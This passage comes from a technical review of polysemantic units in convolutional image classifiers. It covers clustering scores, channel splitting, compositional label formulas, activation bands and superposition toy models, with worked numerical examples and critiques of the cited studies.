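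It is less clear that the formula gives this answer for the right reason. D compares the best and second-best names for the same group, never the names of different groups, so two groups that both clearly match "dog" would get a high D. D can also be low for a group with an obvious meaning. The phrases include the 200 class names of Tiny-ImageNet, and a group of dog faces might match two of the breeds almost equally well. Q has a related problem, because two groups of dogs, one with only Chihuahuas and the other with only retrievers, would match the labels exactly.

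The baseline for S has a worse problem, because Gupta and Kumar randomize the data by rotating all of a unit's vectors together, and a rotation doesn't change any distance. A quarter turn moves the four points of the cat-and-car unit to (0, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 12) and (−5, 12). The two cats are still 5 apart, as are the two cars, and a cat and a car are still 12 or 13 apart, so S is still 0.6. Every unit should therefore come out at about the level of chance on this baseline, however clear its groups, apart from small differences between runs of k-means. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that the calibrated S alone perfectly separated the real units of layer4 from the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. A useful baseline would have to break up the groups, for example by drawing random points from a single cloud with the same centre and spread as the real ones.

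The ranking of units is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar computed the index from the 40 strongest patches instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, even though all 40 patches were among the original 50. With ten patches, the correlation fell to 0.21. They also computed D for 200 units with a different text encoder, the part of CLIP that turns phrases into vectors, and those scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the originals. Gupta and Kumar acknowledged that whether two meanings count as distinct depends on the language model that supplies the names.

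The index may still help pick out units to examine, and channel 1680 may well be polysemantic. But a unit's rank is weak evidence by itself, because another reasonable choice of settings would have given it a different rank.

### Swapping patches between images

Besides sorting photographs, Gupta and Kumar ran a further test on ten units with a high index in layer4. They took an image that excited the unit, replaced the patch that excited it most with another patch, and measured how the activation changed.

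| Replacement | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| A patch from the same group | Rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's typical range |
| A patch from the unit's other group | Fell |
| A patch that excites an unrelated unit | Fell |
| A patch from the same group, placed elsewhere in the image | About zero at the original position |

A fifth condition, altering a different part of the image, also produced no comparable rise. Gupta and Kumar concluded that the groups correspond to features that cause the unit to respond.

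The rise for matching patches supports that conclusion, since a unit responding to the surroundings would have reacted the same way whichever patch was in the middle. But a unit that responds to only one feature would presumably show the same rise. The result for patches from the unit's other group counts against polysemanticity. If a unit responds to both columns and foliage, swapping a column for foliage should leave it strongly active. Instead, the activation fell, as it did with a patch chosen for an unrelated unit.

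One possible explanation is that the unit responds to foliage only when more foliage surrounds it, so a pasted patch lacks the right context. Another is that the edges of the pasted square suppress the response, although they evidently didn't with matching patches. The unit may also respond much more to one group than to the other. Reporting the results for each of the ten units, in each direction, would help distinguish these explanations.

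Even a successful swap wouldn't be the test proposed above for 4e:55, because a patch brings its colour, shine and outline with it. Gupta and Kumar define a patch as the unit's whole receptive field, which in layer4 of ResNet-50 is wider than the image. By that definition, CLIP would have received the entire photograph, including the background, in the sorting step. The patches used for the swaps must have been smaller, because a patch that covers the whole image can't be moved elsewhere in it.

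### Splitting the unit itself

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, rebuilt a ResNet-50 to give each meaning in its penultimate layer its own unit. They looked for units that contribute noticeably to the scores of two classes. For each of these units, they averaged the contributions from the layer below over the training images of each class, then compared the two averages by cosine similarity. The similarity is low when the two classes activate the unit through different units in the layer below. They counted a unit as polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5.

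Their example is channel 1660, which matters for the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The similarity is 0.47, so the channel only just qualifies. They replaced it with three channels:

1. The first keeps the incoming weights except those from lower units that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
2. The second keeps them except those that matter mainly for digital clocks.
3. The third keeps only the weights that belong to neither class in particular. Because the first two channels both contain these, the network subtracts the third from their sum, which restores the original activation exactly.

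On photographs not used for the split, the first new channel responded to digital clocks much as the original did and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the second did the reverse. Images optimized to activate the original channel showed parts of both objects. Those for the new channels were cleaner, though the digital clock channel's images still had traces of cauliflower.

Hesse and colleagues then split every unit in the layer that met their definition. On average, a new channel reached 114 or 125 per cent of the original activation for its own class and −9 or −21 per cent for the other. The third channel was close to zero for both. Removing the inputs that cauliflowers use is bound to reduce the response to cauliflowers, but it could easily have reduced the response to digital clocks as well, and it didn't. The two classes therefore activate the unit through largely separate inputs,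 which is direct evidence against a single shared feature in the layer below. They could still share a feature further down, because two different lower units could both respond to, say, small bright blobs on a dark ground.

The method needs class labels and handles two classes at a time. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. It clusters the contributions to a unit without labels, using an algorithm that also determines the number of groups, and divides the unit's incoming weights among that many subunits. The weight from a lower unit goes entirely to one subunit if it matters only for that subunit's group, and is split equally if it matters for all groups. If a cat-and-car unit has a weight of 6 from a whisker unit and a weight of 2 from a general contrast unit, the cat subunit gets 6 and 1, and the car subunit gets 0 and 1. The subunits always add up to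 the original unit, so the network's output doesn't change. The algorithm finds only one group for some units and leaves them whole.

The arithmetic of the split guarantees unchanged accuracy, so accuracy is no evidence that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues instead compared them with random splits, scoring from 0 to 100 how similar a unit's 100 strongest images are to one another, as represented by the network. In DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, the original units scored 36.2, subunits with randomly divided weights scored 35.7, and subunits that followed the groups scored 64.9. Having more units to spread the images over doesn't explain the gain, so the contributions must contain real groups.

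The only convolutional network Bağcı and colleagues tested was ConvNeXtV2, a more recent design than the ResNets, where splitting units raised the same score from 9.9 to 32.7. They also chose the single concept that best described each unit and measured how well it predicted the unit's activation over all test images, not just the strongest. Splitting raised this second score from 10.5 to 34.1 in DINOv2, but only from 18.2 to 18.5 in ConvNeXtV2. In ConvNeXtV2, splitting a unit therefore made its strongest images more alike but did little to make its activation over the whole range easier to describe with one concept.

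## Naming what a unit responds to, at strong and weak activation

Clustering separates a unit's strongest images into groups, but a person still has to name them. Another approach starts with images whose regions people have already labelled and searches for the label that best matches where the unit fires. Network Dissection does this but keeps only one label per unit. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined labels with OR, AND and NOT. Their method can label a unit "bookcase OR fire station", and a person can then judge whether the two have anything in common.

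### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The labelled pictures came from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs, and the labels cover 1,105 concepts: kinds of scene, objects, parts of objects and colours. The procedure for each unit is:

1. Run the labelled pictures through the network and stretch each activation map to the size of its picture, so that every pixel has an activation.
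2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed. The unit "fires" at the pixels above it, and the method ignores all the others.
3. Score each concept by how well its labelled pixels match the firing pixels.
4. Keep the ten best concepts, extend each of them with every other concept through OR, AND or AND NOT, score the results and keep the ten best again. Repeat until the formulas have ten terms.

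Step 4 is a beam search, and the "beam" is the set of candidates that survive each round. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels that are both firing and labelled) / (pixels that are firing, labelled or both)

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the pictures have 200,000 pixels in all, so the unit fires at 1,000 of them. The numbers below are also made up.

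| Formula | Labelled pixels | Labelled and firing | Firing, labelled or both | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bookcase | 2,000 | 200 | 2,800 | 0.071 |
| bookcase OR fire station | 3,000 | 350 | 3,650 | 0.096 |
| (bookcase OR fire station) AND NOT sky | 2,400 | 330 | 3,070 | 0.107 |

Adding fire stations raises the score because it adds 150 pixels to the overlap and only 850 to the union, a higher ratio than 0.071. Excluding the sky above the fire stations also raises it, because the unit fires at only 20 of the 600 labelled pixels this removes. The actual unit 21 in this layer scored 0.063 for "bookcase" alone, 0.098 for "bookcase OR fire station OR book", and 0.116 for its ten-term formula.

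Longer formulas can correct a misleading name. The best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula includes pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, excludes football fields, and scores 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, and it looked like a bullring detector only because there was no suitable label.

### How good the match is

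The mean IoU over the layer rose from 0.059 with one term to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Even 0.099 is low, because a firing region and a labelled region of the same size would then share only about 18 per cent of their area. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran the same search with three-term formulas and found that the formula covers 15 per cent of the firing region on average. For a typical unit, the formula therefore leaves out most of what the unit responds to strongly.

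The scores are still far above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Mu and Andreas also found that the network classified pictures more accurately when units with a higher IoU were firing, with a correlation of 0.31.

Some of the mismatch comes from the method. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has only 7 by 7 positions for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so an activation map stretched to the picture's size can't follow the outline of a chair. A scene label such as "fire station" covers the whole photograph, including the road, but the unit may respond only to the doors. Mu and Andreas suggested that the unexplained part could also come from noisy activations, units that respond to the wrong things, or concepts that nobody labelled.

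The threshold can also give a pure detector of a rare object a formula that looks polysemantic, because it admits 0.5 per cent of the pixels whatever the unit detects. If a unit detects something that covers only 0.1 per cent of the pixels but also activates weakly elsewhere, at least four out of five admitted pixels must show something else. The unit's IoU with the concept it detects then can't exceed 0.2, and the search will probably add a second concept to the formula to cover the remaining pixels.

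### What 128 units looked like

A unit whose formula has several ORs may still have a single meaning, as unit 106 does with sports fields. Mu and Andreas therefore drew 128 units at random and looked at each unit's pictures alongside its ten-term formula.

| Verdict | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent in words and in appearance | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
| Coherent in appearance only | 28 | "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", which all have vertical rails |
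| Specialized version of a labelled concept | 10 | Water or rivers that aren't blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | Bookcases and fire stations |

They counted the 88 units in the first three rows as meaningful and the other 40, or 31 per cent, as polysemantic. Because they sampled only 128 of the 512 units, the true share could be about seven points higher or lower, even if they judged every sampled unit correctly.

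The list of concepts had no suitable labels for the 28 units in the second row. For example, ADE20K has no label for vertical rails, so the search had to describe them through cradles, buses and fire escapes. Using the formulas alone would have classed 68 of the 128 units (53 per cent) as responding to unrelated things. Inspecting the images reduced that to 40. For some of those 40, the images may also share a property that the inspectors didn't notice.

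Mu and Andreas also published the formulas and pictures for units 0 to 39 without selecting among them, so readers can check some of the verdicts. At least 13 of the 40 are labeled "polysemantic", in line with the rate in the random sample.

| Unit | Three-term formula | IoU with 1 and 10 terms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063, 0.116 | Polysemantic: bookcases, fire stations |
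| 12 | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape | 0.042, 0.085 | Polysemantic: dining rooms, fire escapes, others |
| 16 | indoor skating rink OR indoor basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.031, 0.112 | Polysemantic: gyms, windmills, other |
| 4 | courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom | 0.025, 0.064 | Polysemantic: columns, chandeliers |
| 14 | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers | 0.038, 0.081 | Appearance only: fences, horizontal lines |
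| 7 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.133 | Coherent: fields of plants |

Unit 12 is probably the most convincing case, because a dining-room table and an iron staircase on the outside of a building don't look alike or occur in the same photographs. The windmill in unit 16 is about as hard to connect to the three kinds of sports hall that come before it in the unit's formula. Unit 21 is slightly less clear, because its longer formula also includes garage doors and video shops. Shelves of books, shelves of videos and the doors of a fire station all consist of rectangles in rows. The inspectors accepted "horizontal lines" as the common property of unit 14, so they presumably looked for a similar pattern in unit 21 and didn't find one.

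It is unclear whether unit 4 is polysemantic. Courthouses, throne rooms and ballrooms are all grand places where columns and chandeliers occur together. The unit may respond to columns and chandeliers as two unrelated things that often appear in the same photograph, or it may respond to ornate architecture, in which case it is multifaceted and pure. Testing the unit on pictures of a chandelier in an ordinary living room and of a column in the open air would help to decide.

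Other verdicts seem to apply different standards. Mu and Andreas counted unit 1, "windows/shelves", as coherent, and unit 34, "beds and shelves", as polysemantic. Unit 1's formula lists related concepts, shop windows and several kinds of shop, but so does unit 34's, which lists children's rooms, dormitories and youth hostels. Unit 34's ten-term formula also scores only 0.034, and that of unit 35, "water/other structures", only 0.039. Later work on such formulas treats units below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and a unit that matches no description isn't necessarily polysemantic. Mu and Andreas gave no rule for what counts as unrelated and no measure of how often two inspectors agreed.

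### An igloo in a corridor

Mu and Andreas also tested whether a unit's second meaning can change the network's answer. They studied the ResNet-18 layer just before the class scores. To compute the score for a class, the network averages each unit's activation over the 49 positions, multiplies each average by the unit's weight for that class, and adds up the results. If a unit has a large positive weight for a class, anything that activates the unit raises that class's score.

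One of the units that contribute most to the class "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The change was quite reliable across different igloo sizes and positions, unless the igloo was too small. Pasting a cradle into a street scene to get the answer "fire escape" worked less reliably.

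Averaging explains why the igloo's size matters. Suppose the igloo gives the unit an activation of 10 wherever it appears, the unit's weight for "clean room" is 0.5, and "corridor" is ahead by 1 point. An igloo that covers 4 of the 49 positions raises the average by 0.82 and the "clean room" score by 0.41, which isn't enough to change the answer. One that covers 16 positions raises the score by 1.63, which changes the answer to "clean room".

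Mu and Andreas then showed the altered picture to an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365, and the change from "corridor" to "clean room" did not carry over. They concluded that the change is specific to the original network. Another alteration did carry over to many of the models. A unit that fires for water that isn't blue contributes to "swimming hole", and when they made the water in a picture blue, the answer became "grotto". They took this as a sign that the training photographs are biased, since separately trained networks made the same mistake.

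Like the baseball pasted into a photograph of a whale, the igloo shows that a unit's double role can affect the network's answer. But the unit may respond to something that ice and clean rooms share. Both are white and smooth, and a unit for white, smooth surfaces would produce the same result. Pasting in a white object that isn't made of ice, such as a refrigerator, would test this explanation. An igloo also excites many other units, which could have caused part of the change in the answer. Repeating the test with this unit's activation held at its original value would show how much of the change depends on it.

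### Which activations count

The evidence so far covers only the strongest 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations, and the unit may respond to different things at lower levels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that names units by using CLIP to compare their activations with phrases, includes a small check of this. For the most interpretable units in two layers each of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, it shows pictures sampled from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of activations. The names tended to fit the pictures from the top 0.1 per cent well. Pictures from the top 1 and 5 per cent showed quite different concepts, only slightly related to the name, although units for simple properties such as colours stayed more consistent.

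This is partly what one would expect from any specific detector. The ImageNet validation set, for instance, has 50 photographs per class. For a perfect lighthouse detector, the 50 lighthouse photographs would fill the top 0.1 per cent of activations, and the other 450 photographs in the top 1 per cent would have to show something else. The unit would still be a lighthouse detector unless those others excited it almost as strongly.

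The developers of CLIP-Dissect went further two years later. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different and hard to predict from the top ones. They proposed describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single name. A made-up description might be

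activation ≈ 8 · lighthouse + 3 · white tower + 1 · sea

so that a picture of a white tower by the sea should give about 4. One can test such a description by predicting the unit's activations on new pictures, and it covers weak responses as well as strong ones. It also changes the question. A unit with a long list of small weights isn't clearly pure or polysemantic, and someone still has to decide how large a weight must be to count as a meaning.

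La Rosa and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 layer, ADE20K labels and kind of formula as Mu and Andreas, but applied the formulas to the whole range of activations. For each unit, k-means divided all the activations above zero into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and a beam search found the best three-term formula for each band. For the last column of the table, they removed the activations in one band and counted how often the network's answer changed.

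| Band | Mean IoU | Units with a default label | Answers that change without the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The weakest band has the best IoU, but its formulas are mostly unions of colours or very general things, such as "black OR blue OR grey" or "black OR blue OR sky", and the same few recur across many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks and got similar formulas in every band. These are therefore the default labels the search returns when the activations follow no pattern.

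This follows from how IoU is calculated. Suppose a unit fires at random over 30 per cent of all pixels. A label that covers half of the pixels will overlap with the firing region on 15 per cent of all pixels, giving an IoU of 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. A label that covers 1 per cent of the pixels will have an IoU of about 0.01. When the firing region is large and random, the search therefore gets its highest IoU by collecting the labels that cover the most pixels. An IoU of 0.27 in the weakest band is no evidence that the unit recognizes anything there.

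The formulas become more specific in the higher activation bands. Those for unit 455 name streets in every band, with more specific surroundings in the higher ones, which La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization. Those for unit 368 instead name a windmill in one band, a closet in another and an amusement park in a third. Mu and Andreas looked only at the top 0.5 per cent of activations, so they might well have classed such a unit as pure, because only one of its meanings would have been above the threshold.

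La Rosa and colleagues then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, as Mu and Andreas had done. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels in all its bands were related. About 85 per cent of the units were polysemantic by this criterion. They warned in a footnote that the evaluation is subjective and the numbers are only an indication.

The paper doesn't explain how the inspectors treated default labels. If 93 per cent of units have a default label in the weakest band, and a label such as "black OR blue OR grey" counts as unrelated to streets, then at most 7 per cent of units could have passed. About 15 per cent did, so the inspectors must have disregarded default labels in at least some units, or found them related to the labels in stronger bands. A stricter or looser treatment of default labels could probably change the 85 per cent figure considerably.

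A second doubt concerns the middle bands. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that weaker activations tend to cover the surroundings of the object that excites the unit most. Stretching the activation map probably contributes to this. If one position in the 7 by 7 map has an activation of 10 and its neighbour has 0, the pixels between them get values such as 7.5, 5 and 2.5. Every strong response therefore has a ring of medium and weak values around it, and the search will label that ring with whatever is next to the object. A tower detector would get "sky" in a lower band even if the sky had no effect on it. Some inspectors would consider tower and sky related, but a windmill can stand next to almost anything, so a windmill detector could get a label that looks unrelated.

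Removing any one band of activations changes between 9.7 and 13.8 per cent of the network's answers (last column of the table), and removing the strongest band has only a slightly larger effect than removing the others. La Rosa's later *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) repeats the point and argues that a network which relied only on the highest activations should have been affected most by their removal. This is a fair argument against ignoring the lower range, but it does not show that weak activations have a meaning of their own. The network averages over positions, so a hundred activations of 1 add as much to a class score as ten activations of 10, and removing a weak band can change the answer because the band contains many activations. La Rosa accepted this for the weakest band, describing activations with default labels as less important than the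 others and impossible to link to any specific behaviour.

The figures of 31 and 85 per cent describe the same layer of the same network, and both can be right because the first covers only the top 0.5 per cent of activations and the second covers all five activation bands. The definition of a polysemantic unit covers only strong responses, so the weakest band shouldn't count, but the top 0.5 per cent is a narrow reading of "strong". A count restricted to the two highest bands would come closer to the definition than either figure, but La Rosa and colleagues published only the total for all five.

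### What an exact search changes

All of these formulas came from beam searches, which can miss the best one. If a concept scores badly on its own, the search drops it in the first round, even if it would have worked well in combination with another. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first appeared November 2025) presents a search that is certain to find the best formula of up to three terms.

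There are about 15 billion such formulas for the 1,198 concepts, too many to score one by one. The search avoids most of them by calculating the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, which is the largest possible overlap divided by the smallest possible union. Suppose a unit fires at 1,000 pixels, a partial formula overlaps with 50 of them, and two more concepts could together add at most 40. Then no extension can score above 90/1,000, or 0.09. If the search has already found a formula that scores 0.10, it can discard the partial formula and all its extensions. The search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search, which scores only about 54,000 formulas.

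The exact search returned a different formula for 9 per cent of units in the ResNet-18. The shares were 23 per cent for an AlexNet and 39 per cent for a DenseNet-161, both also trained on Places365. Some of the changed formulas contain the same concepts and differ only in how they connect them. In the ResNet-18, about three-quarters of the changed formulas, or 7 per cent of all units, contain different concepts. Four of these are examples of how the change can affect a verdict.

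| Unit | Beam search | Exact search | IoU, beam and exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR indoor control tower OR dinette | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.0875, 0.1001 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0435, 0.0466 |
| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0687, 0.0691 |
| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0451, 0.0508 |

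Unit 39 responds to a single concept, bedding, according to its beam-search formula, but its exact formula lists pillows, pool tables and swimming pools, which makes it look polysemantic. Unit 56 changes in the opposite direction, because its exact formula drops the lamps and leaves only dining-room furniture. Unit 41 may simply respond to pink, the colour of meat and some mountains. The exact formula suggests this, although neither formula names the colour directly.

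Units 30 and 39 also appear in Mu and Andreas's published list. They described unit 30 as a porch detector, and their three-term formula for it is the one in the beam-search column. Tables in dining rooms don't fit the word "porch" well, so this verdict may need rechecking. Their formula for unit 39 already contained pillows, pool tables and swimming pools, probably because they kept ten candidates after the first round, whereas La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search kept five.

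The exact search also revealed conditions that could not be tested on the labelled pictures. For one unit, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which reads as if the unit responded to ball pits except in dining rooms. No labelled picture shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the exception can't be tested for ball pits. The exact search applied it only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

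Nobody has published a new hand count based on the exact formulas. Even if every unit whose concepts changed were also judged differently, and all in the same direction, the 31 per cent would move by only about seven points. However, the exact search covers three-term formulas, while Mu and Andreas used ten terms. The fit also improved very little, with the mean IoU rising from 0.073 to 0.077 among the ResNet-18 units that got a new formula. A perfect search over the same labels therefore leaves nearly all of the mismatch, and the likelier causes are the missing labels, the coarse activation maps and the units themselves.

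## Where the second meaning comes from

Knowing what excites a unit doesn't explain why it responds to all of those things. The best clue from a full-sized image classifier is in the weights of InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues traced a car signal from one layer to the next.

### From a car unit to dog units

Unit 4c:447 detects cars from their parts. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of the area the filter covers and for wheels at the bottom. In a simplified version, the filter has a weight of 1 for a window unit in its upper rows, a weight of 1 for a wheel unit in its lower rows, zeros elsewhere and a bias of −5. If each unit has an activation of 4 where its part appears, a car gives 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. A wheel alone, as on a bicycle, gives 4 − 5 = −1, and wheels above windows give −5. The ReLU sets both to zero.

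The next layer, mixed4d, has no matching car unit. Instead, the car signal goes to several units that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". The network already had a pure car unit before the mixing, which suggests that it did not mix cars and dogs because they were hard to separate. The researchers' explanation was that if cars don't need units of their own, the network can use those units for something more important. ImageNet has only about ten classes for kinds of car, compared with 120 for breeds of dog.

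Training has no intentions, so "deliberate" can only mean that training kept this arrangement because it reduced the network's errors. The weights alone don't show that, because they would look the same if training had merely failed to remove the arrangement. The inference also requires 4c:447 to be pure, and Olah and colleagues published much less evidence for that than for the curve detectors.

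The network's layout also gives the conclusion some support. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip its modules, so any information the last layers use to recognize cars must pass through mixed4d. If no unit there is reserved for cars, mixed units must carry that information, either as a car signal or as separate signals for parts such as wheels and windows. Nobody seems to have published a test that sets the weights from 4c:447 to the dog units to zero and checks whether the network still recognizes cars.

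Mixing two features in one unit is harmless only if later layers can separate them. Olah and colleagues argued that later layers can do this as long as cars and dogs don't occur together. That condition is a little easier to meet than it sounds, because a dog on the left of a photograph and a car on the right excite the unit at different places on its activation map. Mixing becomes a problem when the two overlap, for example when a dog leans out of a car window.

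### Five features in four units

Olah and colleagues called this superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues explained that a layer can store more features than it has units because the features' directions overlap.

In a made-up layer, each of four units detects a different kind of dog. A dog raises the unit for its kind by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. A car raises all four by 0.5. Two units in the next layer take these activations as input. The "car reader" adds the four activations and subtracts 1. The "dog reader", meant to detect the first kind of dog, doubles the first activation and subtracts 1. Both then apply a ReLU.

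| In the picture | The four units | Car reader | Dog reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A dog of the first kind | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| That dog and a car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Dogs of the first and second kinds | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

When only one thing is present, both readers give exactly the right value, even though the layer stores five features in four units. When the dog and the car appear together, both readers give 2 instead of 1. The car reader would give the same value for a car one and a half times as strong.

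Two dogs are worse, because they make the car reader respond as if there were a car. Changing the weights can't prevent this for every pair of dogs. Whatever the weights, the average total over the six possible pairs equals the total for a car, so at least one pair gives a total at least as high as a car's.

The errors shrink as the layer gets wider. If the car raises 100 dog units by 0.1 each, a later unit that weights each of them by 0.1 gets 1 from a car and 0.1 from a dog. A small negative bias then removes the 0.1. More generally, a layer with 100 units can have only 100 perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

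A layer can be in superposition without having polysemantic units. The 100-unit layer is in superposition because it stores 101 features, but a car barely excites any one of its units, so none responds strongly to two things. In the four-unit layer, the car response is half as strong as the dog response, and a researcher who looked only at each unit's top nine photographs would probably record four dog detectors. Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. The rotated cat and car features described earlier made a unit polysemantic in a layer that had enough units for both.

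*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines a layer as having superposition when its feature directions overlap and a single method of reading the layer recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Knowing what excites each unit does not show that either condition holds.

### When small networks share units

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, where they could decide what the features were. The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero most of the time and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one and tries to rebuild the original:

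h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training reduces the squared error for each feature, multiplied by a number that sets how important the feature is.

The smallest case has two features and room for one number. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or store both with opposite signs, as h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is present, with a value of 0.8, h is 0.8 and the ReLUs return 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, with a value of 0.6, h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, also correct. If both are present, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, both too low by 0.6.

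Whether sharing pays depends on how often the features collide. For two equally important features, the average errors work out as follows.

| How often each feature is present | Error if the network drops one feature | Error if it stores them as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when each feature is present less than about 57 per cent of the time. It also depends on the features' relative importance. If each feature is present 10 per cent of the time, sharing is worthwhile only if the less important feature is at least 6 per cent as important as the other. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between not representing a feature, giving it its own dimension and having it share one with other features.

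Larger networks followed the same pattern. With 20 features and five dimensions to store them in, a network trained on features that were always present kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored extra ones in pairs of opposites, starting with the less important. When they were very rare, all the features shared dimensions. Without the ReLU at the output, features never shared dimensions, however rare they were, because the network could not remove the interference.

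These results make the explanation for the dog units more plausible, because cars and any particular kind of dog are both absent from most positions in most photographs. But in this experiment the compressed numbers don't go through a ReLU of their own, so single units have no special status and the result is about directions.

Another experiment used units more like those of a classifier. The network had to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two ReLU units per feature, but it had fewer than that. When the features were rare, it shared units among them. In one arrangement described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a unit that responded to one feature also excited the output for another, and a second unit inhibited that output to cancel the error.

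Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The main obstacle is that the argument from economy depends on the number of features, which the experimenters chose. Nobody knows how many features mixed4d would store if it had unlimited room.

### How much of a unit each feature gets

Sharing can be a matter of degree. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured it by a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, then

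Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

In the four-unit example, the car's direction has length 1 and a dot product of 0.5 with each of the four dog directions. The car's capacity is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 0.5. Each dog overlaps only with the car and has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The five capacities add up to 3.7, just under the maximum of 4 for a layer with four units.

Scherlis and colleagues then asked how a network should divide its capacity among features to minimize its error. They used a small network with quadratic activations because they could solve it exactly. The best division puts each additional amount of capacity into the feature where it would reduce the error most. As a result, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and the ones in between share dimensions.

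The size of the middle group depends on the kurtosis k of the features, a measure of how much their variation comes from rare, extreme values. If a feature is usually zero and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, k is 1 divided by the proportion of inputs in which it is present. Sharing is never worthwhile if k is 3 or less, which for such features means being present in at least a third of inputs. When k is above 3, features share if their importance lies between 2/(k − 1) times a threshold and that threshold. This range runs from 22 to 100 per cent of the threshold for features present in a tenth of inputs, and from 2 to 100 per cent for features present in a hundredth.

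This agrees with the economy explanation, but it also implies that the dog features that share units with cars are not among the network's most important ones, since those get a whole dimension each and so have directions perpendicular to all the others. This is possible because a network that has to tell so many breeds apart needs many detectors that each help with only a few breeds. A general dog-head detector, which helps with most breeds, should not also respond to cars. Someone could check this in mixed4d. Scherlis and colleagues left out units that are polysemantic because of rotation alone.

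### Two meanings by accident

The economy explanation assumes that the network is short of units. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that a unit can acquire two meanings even when there are more than enough units for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so one unit will by chance respond to airplanes slightly more than the others, and training strengthens that link. If training also penalizes activations, that unit gradually becomes the only one that represents airplanes. If the same unit also started with the strongest response to dogs, it may end up representing both.

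In a layer with m units, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading unit, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In the model that Lecomte and colleagues studied, about half of the pairs that start with the same leading unit still share it after training, so roughly n²/(4m) units should end up with two meanings. They trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the number of polysemantic units was close to what the formula predicts. The prediction is 64 for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest, which has 16 units for every feature.

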